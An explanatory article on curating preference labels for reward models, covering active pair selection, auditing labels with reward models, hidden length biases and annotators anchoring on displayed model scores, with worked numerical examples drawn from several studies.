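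People supplied a small share of the labels but made a large difference. In an experiment on the first round, filtering the data with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model. Fewer than 20 annotators produced a total of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, which is less than half a percent of the number of pairs kept.

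The accuracy of the automatic stage is less certain. The paper reports 86% agreement, apparently with human judgements, on pairs that the two reward models kept and 92% on pairs that they flipped. If the 86% rate held for all 26 million pairs, people would disagree with about 3.6 million of the labels. The developers acknowledge that they lacked the resources to check the flipped pairs rigorously, and that their evidence for using them is that benchmark scores rose.

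### Near-ties or large gaps?

Using scores to choose which pairs to label in the first place is called active learning. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* improves on the simple rule of asking about near-ties. For each pair it computes an estimated margin *m* and a confidence interval from *m* − *D* to *m* + *D*, then asks people about the pair with the largest value of

$$D - |m|$$

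A pair's score is positive only when the interval around its margin includes zero, so that the winner is still in doubt. A pair with a margin of 3 ± 2 scores 2 − 3 = −1, and a pair with a margin of 0.2 ± 0.5 scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The rule picks the second pair, although its interval is much narrower, because the winner of the first is already clear.

This can save many labels. Suppose a model must learn 100 separate features, and each feature has one pair that depends on it alone. The margin is 1 for 99 of these pairs and 0.1 for the last. Ignoring constants and logarithms, always labelling the pair with the widest interval takes on the order of 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels to determine the winner of every pair, while the new rule takes about 100 + 1/0.1² = 200. In tests on HH-RLHF, the new rule also led to better predictions of held-out choices than five alternatives.

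Selecting only the pairs with the smallest reward margins can work far worse than random selection. It did in a synthetic test where 40 of 100 pairs were near-ties that depended on much the same features, because most of the labels went to those pairs and gave little information about the other 60.

The intervals are valid only if the true margin is a weighted sum of the model's features. Otherwise this rule, like simpler near-tie rules, can skip pairs on which the reward model is confident but wrong.

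Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, recommend choosing pairs with large predicted score gaps instead. They had 30 open language models answer each prompt, estimated the score and uncertainty of every answer, and tried several rules for picking two answers to label. They then used each dataset to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the gains over the untrained models, in percentage points. The policy column averages four benchmarks.

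| Rule for choosing the two answers | Policy | Reward model on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| The most uncertain comparison | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two answers that are each likely to be the best | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| The largest plausible gap in quality | +12.0 | +33.9 |

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen for a large gap between the two answers did better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues explain that older rules for choosing pairs often select two strong answers, which gives a noisy label and little contrast to learn from.

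The two recommendations suit different purposes. Each label on a near-tie helps a team learn about the scores, while pairs with large gaps give a policy clear examples of good and bad answers. A team can seek out large gaps only if it has many answers to each prompt, which it does not have when checking an existing dataset. In ActiveUltraFeedback, a language model supplied all the labels, so the savings in human labelling are a projection.

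Active selection brought little benefit in other experiments. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, repeatedly drew new answers from a policy as it trained. Their selection rule favoured prompts on which the policy was uncertain, and then pairs of answers with a large gap in implicit reward. Policies trained on these pairs won no more often than policies trained on random pairs, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The one exception was Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness data, where some runs with random pairs badly damaged the model's general abilities and active selection largely prevented this. They tested only one selection method, on models with up to 7 billion parameters, and used models both to label the pairs and to judge the trained policies.

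*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested active selection on simulated control tasks. With simulated labels, the paper's active method mostly matched or beat its rivals. With labels from crowdworkers, no method did better than its own random version. Reward models fitted to the crowdworkers' labels were generally poor, so the test may have been too noisy to reveal a modest advantage.

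### Which side of a disagreement is wrong?

Researchers also use reward models to audit labels that people or language models have already given. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) had eight leading public reward models vote on every pair in HH-RLHF, also known as Anthropic-HH:

| Reward models that agreed with the label | Share of helpfulness pairs | Share of harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
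|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

For more than 25% of the labels, fewer than half of the reward models agreed with the label. To find out why, Yeh and colleagues had three people relabel 40 pairs from each of the four groups. These annotators could also mark both answers as good or both as bad, and they explained their choices.

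When more reward models agreed with the original label, the new annotators also agreed with it more often. When all eight disagreed with it, the label was often plainly wrong. In one such pair, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The response labelled better suggests talking to the dog and letting it say what it needs, while the other suggests a bed and toys. Yeh and colleagues attributed the disagreement to mislabelling in 64% of the pairs where all eight reward models and most of the new annotators rejected the original label. The sample was small, and their percentages are consistent with 21 pairs out of 33.

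Other disagreements had no correct side. In another pair, the user asks which breed of dog is smallest. In one answer the assistant says it doesn't know, and in the other it asks whether the user has a specific type of dog in mind. Where the new annotators disagreed with one another, the main causes were different thresholds for a good answer (37%), different criteria (29%) and questions that were a matter of taste (28%). Mislabelling explained only 2%. In the harmlessness data, both answers were often bad, which neither a reward model nor an annotator with two options can express.

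Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, ran a similar audit with a single reward model, FsfairX. In four of the five public datasets, it scored the labelled winner higher in only 70–80% of pairs. They suggest that some of the labels were arbitrary or that the answers were nearly identical. But the reward model may also have been wrong. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, FsfairX matches only 63.1% of the human votes in PPE, so it could easily disagree with a quarter of the labels in a dataset with no mistakes.

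The rate of disagreement cannot show whether the label or the reward model is wrong. Suppose 90% of a dataset's labels are right, a reward model picks the right answer in 75% of pairs, and the two make errors independently. The label is right and the model is wrong in 22.5% of pairs, and the reverse is true in 7.5%. They therefore disagree on 30% of pairs, and the label is right in three-quarters of these.

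If we swap the two accuracies, so that 75% of the labels are right and the model is right 90% of the time, the labels and the model again disagree on 30% of pairs, but now the label is wrong in three-quarters of those pairs. A team that flips every disputed label ends up with the reward model's own choices. This lowers label accuracy from 90% to 75% in the first case and raises it from 75% to 90% in the second. To find out which case applies, the team needs people to judge a sample of the disputed pairs.

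Yeh and colleagues used their results to clean the dataset automatically. They flipped a label when all eight reward models scored the rejected response higher, and removed a harmlessness pair when only one to three models scored the chosen response higher. GPT-4o judged that a policy trained on the cleaned data did at least as well as one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts. Cleaning with models trained on HH-RLHF itself worked less well, and Yeh and colleagues warn that such models can absorb the dataset's mistakes. For new data collection, they suggest that annotators recheck any label that every reward model's scores contradict, and that more people judge the pairs on which the models' scores disagree.

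### A mistake that the scores hide

A constructed example shows what happens when a reward model absorbs mistakes from its labels. A language model labels 10,000 pairs and gets 2,000 wrong. In 1,200 of these, it chose a longer answer that was worse. The other 800 mistakes have nothing to do with length. A reward model trained on all 10,000 labels learns to favour length, so it gives large positive margins to the 1,200 pairs in which length misled the language model. The team then accepts, checks or flips labels according to their margins, as in RLTHF:

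| Margin | What the team does | Pairs | Wrong labels before | Wrong labels after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Accepts the label | 6,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Middle | Keeps the label for now | 3,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Low | Asks people | 600 | 300 | 0 |
| Strongly negative | Flips the label | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| All | | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,700 |

The human checks look very efficient. People find 300 mistakes in the 600 labels they inspect, whereas 600 labels chosen at random would contain about 120, since 20% of the labels in the whole dataset are wrong. These results give no indication that most of the mistakes are outside the 600 inspected labels.

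Flipping corrects 200 wrong labels but also reverses 200 right ones. In this example, the right ones are pairs in which the shorter answer deserved to win, which is why the reward model gave them strongly negative margins. After the flip, their labels wrongly favour the longer answer. The share of mistakes that favour length rises from 60% (1,200 of 2,000) to 82% (1,400 of 1,700), and the next reward model will learn to favour length from these labels.

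Even if people labelled all 4,000 pairs outside the high-margin group and corrected every mistake there, 12% of the labels in the dataset would still be wrong.

The team could find the hidden mistakes by asking people to label a random sample of the high-margin pairs without seeing the scores or the existing labels. In a sample of 200, we would expect about 40 wrong labels. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate would then be 15% to 26%, or 900 to 1,600 of the 6,000 labels. If all these pairs had margins of at least 3 and the margins were calibrated, the sample should contain no more than about 10 wrong labels. Regressional Goodhart would cause some excess, but four times as many would be a clear warning against relying on the margins.

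The sample could also reveal the cause. Suppose the labelled winner is the longer answer in 3,600 of the 6,000 high-margin pairs. The sample would then contain about 120 such pairs and about 80 others. If roughly a third of the labels in the first group were wrong and the second group had no mistakes, the team could have people check the 3,600 pairs and leave the other 2,400 alone.

A small sample can miss wrong labels. RLTHF checked less than 0.1% of its data, which would be at most 10 pairs here. Ten pairs would contain no wrong labels 11% of the time and at most one 38% of the time. Even finding no wrong labels in 200 pairs would rule out only error rates above about 1.5%, or 90 wrong labels among the 6,000.

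The estimate from a random sample also depends on the people who label it. If the annotators themselves favour longer answers and miss half of the mistakes, they will report about 20 wrong labels instead of 40. The team would then estimate that 600 of the high-margin labels are wrong, when the true number is 1,200.

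## What happens when annotators see a model's judgement?

Annotators who see a model's judgement tend to move towards it, even when it is wrong, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Anchoring can improve labels when the model knows more than the annotator. It also makes the model look more accurate than it is, because the team compares the model with labels the model influenced. The evidence comes mostly from fact-checking and text classification, and nobody appears to have tested what happens when annotators see a reward model's scores for two answers.

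### Dividing the work by confidence

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users was accurate. Trained fact-checkers supplied the reference labels, three to a sentence. The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, fine-tuned to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

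The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences. The 475 crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The overall gain is only 1.6 points because the 11-point improvement applies only to the 280 sentences, which make up 15% of the set. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

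### Evidence without a verdict

They then tested whether the AI's output could help people with the difficult sentences. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, received different assistance. One group received none, one saw only search results, and one saw two outputs supporting opposite verdicts. The others saw various combinations of selected quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. Everyone who had assistance also read a warning that it could be wrong.

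The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

| What people saw | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

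Search results with quotations were the only form of assistance that clearly raised accuracy. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when it was right, but made them rely on it far too much when it was wrong.

People who saw only a verdict and a confidence percentage, the closest thing in this study to a reward margin, also over-relied on the AI. The regression implies that they were about nine points less accurate than people working alone on the sentences the AI got wrong, even though the confidence shown for those sentences was never above 62%. Showing a verdict alone also seemed to lower accuracy on these sentences, but that difference could be due to chance.

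In a separate test, people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but those who saw the reasoning and verdict still over-relied on them.

Jain and colleagues tested how much the quotations could add to the combined system by collecting more ratings per sentence from 264 people who saw them. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences, which raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. The researchers acknowledge that some of this increase may have come from practice, because many of these people had already taken part in earlier rounds.

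A later round supports that explanation. By then, unassisted individual annotators were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Combining their majority vote with the AI's confident verdicts gave 90.3% accuracy, and showing them quotations raised this only to 90.5%. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Assistance that helps new annotators may therefore become useless or harmful as they improve.

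### Suggestions in subjective tasks

Factual claims have reference labels, so researchers can tell when a person has accepted an AI's mistake. Preferences often lack such labels, which makes *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) a useful comparison. In the study, 410 annotators made over 7,000 annotations of excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston, choosing labels from a list of themes. Five people judged each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

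Some annotators worked unaided. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B, either as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted. Only the New York excerpts, which were about Covid vaccination, had all of these versions.

On those excerpts, the majority of unaided annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. When annotators saw the suggestions, the majority chose 81–87% of them, depending on how they were presented. All five annotators agreed with 8% of GPT-4's labels when unaided, and with 28–38% when they saw them. The suggestions made annotators feel more confident but did not make them faster.

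GPT-4's suggestions also changed what the dataset appeared to show. Unaided annotators found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccination decision on data, while those who saw the suggestions as plain text found 19.

Schroeder and colleagues then compared GPT-4's labels with both sets of human labels. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that were correct with the share of correct labels that it found, and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4's labels were the same in both tests, but its average score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

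The assisted labels were not necessarily worse. Unaided crowdworkers agreed with one another only weakly or moderately, and they may have missed themes that GPT-4 identified. But the higher F1 score can't show which labels were better, because it would have risen whether the suggestions were good or bad. Higher agreement between annotators can't show this either when they have all seen the same suggestion.

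### Which mistakes do people catch?

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure attributed on screen to an AI, but the researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted errors in some. They randomly assigned people to eight versions of the task, then measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures.

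In half of the versions, anyone who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one. These people rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, so their accuracy hardly changed. Similarly, annotators will probably disagree with a score less often if they must write a justification only when they disagree.

Neither showing people three wrong figures at the start nor offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made a clear difference. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 people who had completed a survey about AI beforehand, sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

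Whether people caught an error depended most on its type. They caught 82% of figures with altered digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Human review of this kind would remove many slips but leave most of the conceptual mistakes in the data.

All participants saw suggested figures, so the study cannot show how many of the errors people would have avoided without the suggestions. They may have missed some errors because the tables were difficult, rather than because they relied too much on the suggestions.

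### Assistance that improved labels

An earlier experiment had more encouraging results. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, had 21 students classify tweets by their attitude to government measures. Seven students worked unaided, seven saw suggestions from a fixed model, and seven saw suggestions from a model that was retrained on each student's own labels in the second round. On 60 tweets that experts had also labelled, the unaided students were 71% accurate and those with the fixed model were 91% accurate. Agreement between students, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.48 in the unaided group and 0.78 in the fixed-model group.

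The suggestions on those 60 tweets were unusually good. They matched the experts' labels 97% of the time, partly because the tweets came from the same set of 200 that the researchers had used to develop the model. The model's accuracy on held-out tweets was 68%. The experiment therefore shows that good suggestions help novices, but it provides little evidence about the effect of bad ones.

The students rejected many suggestions on new tweets. They accepted 72–73% of the fixed model's suggestions in both rounds, so they did not become more trusting over time. They often corrected obvious mistakes, such as the model labelling a tweet about Naomi Campbell's protective suit as a comment on government policy. Retraining the model on students' own labels did not generally make them accept more suggestions, though the effect varied between students.

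*Skywork-Reward-V2* tested the effect of assisting annotators as they labelled preference pairs. It had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, then trained a reward model on each set. The table shows how much each set raised the average benchmark score from a starting point of 71.0.

| What annotators had | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
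| Also a language model's description of the task and the qualities to look for | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, leading language models and a strict protocol | 3.2 |

The gain of 3.2 points is much larger than the difference of up to 0.6 points that the developers found between the three sets before the experiment. But it isn't clear which part of the full protocol produced the gain. Annotators had to use a search engine when checking facts, and have a language model run code to see whether it worked. They could also consult language models about other pairs, but the protocol prohibited relying entirely on them. As in the DeepMind study, much of this help gave people better evidence for their own judgement. The experiment did not measure how often annotators followed bad advice from the language models.

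### Would annotators follow a reward score?

The closest experiment to showing annotators a reward score used paths through a simple computer game instead of written answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), participants learned the rules of a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then chose between pairs of short paths.

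The researchers kept data from 39 participants who saw the points each path collected, 43 who saw each path's regret (how far it falls short of the best possible play) and 42 who saw neither. The path with more points can also have more regret, because a vehicle can collect a coin while driving away from its destination. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but in both groups that saw one, choices fitted the displayed number significantly better than the choices of people who saw neither.

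This shows that a number on the screen can change which of two options people prefer, even when they already know how the scoring works. The researchers calculated both numbers from the game's true rewards, so the result doesn't show how people respond to a wrong number, and a reward model's score can be wrong. Reward functions trained on the influenced choices were usually better than those trained on ordinary choices, as one would expect when the displayed number is correct.

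Annotators comparing written answers could be more or less easily influenced than these players. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often have no settled preference when asked a question and construct one from cues in the context. If so, a score could be one of those cues and influence annotators most when they have no strong view about a pair. But an unexplained score of 2.3 may be less persuasive than a paragraph of reasoning. The existing studies suggest that some anchoring is likely, but a team cannot use them to predict how much.

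### How copying inflates agreement

A constructed example shows why this matters for measuring a reward model. Suppose that annotators who cannot see the scores agree with a reward model on 70% of pairs. The team then displays the scores, and in a random 30% of pairs the annotators copy the model's choice. In the other 70%, they judge for themselves as before. Measured agreement becomes

$$0.3 \times 100\% + 0.7 \times 70\% = 79\%$$

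The reward model appears nine points better, although it has not improved. Of every 10,000 pairs, 900 that would have shown a disagreement no longer do.

The team can't work backwards from the 79%, because many combinations of agreement and copying produce it:

| Agreement without seeing scores | Pairs in which annotators copy | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 0% | 79% |
| 70% | 30% | 79% |
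| 58% | 50% | 79% |
| 50% | 58% | 79% |

In the last row, the scores are no better than a coin toss.

Copying the model's judgement may still improve the labels if the model is usually right when it and the annotator disagree. But the agreement rate cannot show which of them is right, just as it cannot for disputed labels in an existing dataset.

### What the next reward model learns

Suppose annotators working alone would choose the longer answer in 50% of pairs, but the reward model scores it higher in 60%. If annotators copy the model in 30% of pairs, they will choose the longer answer 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 50% = 53% of the time. A new reward model trained on these labels will learn a slight preference for length that the annotators do not have.

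This preference does not necessarily grow. If the new model scores the longer answer higher in 53% of pairs, and annotators copy it as often as before, the longer answer will win only 50.9% of pairs in the next round. The bias stays the same only if training amplifies it enough that labels favouring the longer answer in 53% of pairs produce a model that scores it higher in 60%. With stronger amplification, the bias grows each round.

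Amplification of that size is plausible. In Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT data, people chose the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs. If scores and lengths were normally distributed, the reward model's correlation of 0.72 with length would mean that it scored the longer answer higher about 76% of the time. (The two figures come from different sets of answers, so the comparison is rough.)

Testing the new model on held-out pairs from the same annotation project would not reveal the problem, because annotators would have copied the old model's choices there too. A new model that reproduced the old one's rankings would score 79%.

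Accuracy can be a poor warning of errors in the training labels, even when the test labels are clean. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed random labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the altered data. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. Its average margin was more sensitive, and halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, compared with about 33% for a larger model with 2 billion parameters.

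Wu also compared reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins to reversing the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs did far more damage. This is a concern when annotators see scores if, as seems likely, they follow them most readily on close pairs.

Randomly reversed labels contradict one another, which shrinks the margins and alerts the team to a problem. Labels copied from a reward model, however, all follow that model's pattern, so a new model should fit them easily and may give them large margins. The mistakes would then look like reliable labels, as with the shared errors in RLTHF.

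### Keeping some judgements independent

The simplest remedy is to record the annotator's choice before displaying the score. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its writer, has annotators choose their labels before they see a language model's. An expert then reviews the cases where the two differ, so the model's labels can still reveal oversights. For example, annotators had missed that someone who writes "This doesn't look vegetarian!" is probably vegetarian. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier research in which requiring people to decide before seeing AI advice reduced over-reliance on it.

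The team should store both the choice an annotator makes before seeing the reward model's score and the revised choice made afterwards. Comparing the first choices with the scores shows how well the reward model agrees with people. The revised choices may be better training labels, but the team can establish this only on pairs where it has good reason to think it knows the right answer.

Annotators can change their minds even without seeing a score. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 73.9% of cases where they had strongly preferred it and 58.6% of cases where they had slightly preferred it. A team that shows annotators the score and then asks for a new judgement should therefore compare the results with those of annotators who judge twice without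 seeing a score.

Asking annotators whether the score influenced them is unlikely to be enough. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between two answers and then had to justify their choice. On some trials, the screen showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They did not report the swap 91% of the time, and often gave reasons for preferring the rejected answer.

Having people label a random sample of pairs without seeing the scores avoids this reliance on self-report. In the example, a blind sample of 500 pairs would give an estimate of about 70% agreement, with a 95% confidence interval from 66% to 74%, which excludes the 79% measured when annotators could see the scores. A sample of 100 would give an interval from 61% to 79%, which is too wide to be much use.

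The difference also measures how much annotators copied the model. Agreement rose by 9 of a possible 30 points, so annotators abandoned 30% of their disagreements with the model. The blind pairs must come from the same pool as the others, and the annotators should be equally skilled. Otherwise the difference could be due to harder pairs or, as in the DeepMind study, more practised annotators.

A team can measure over-reliance directly by planting pairs that have an obvious winner and a deliberately wrong score. Some annotators would judge these pairs with the score and others without it. If 95% choose the right answer without the score and 80% with it, showing the score has caused mistakes on 15% of the planted pairs. The rate on ordinary pairs could well be higher, because an obviously wrong score is easier to reject. The team should leave the planted pairs out of the training data or give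 them the correct labels.
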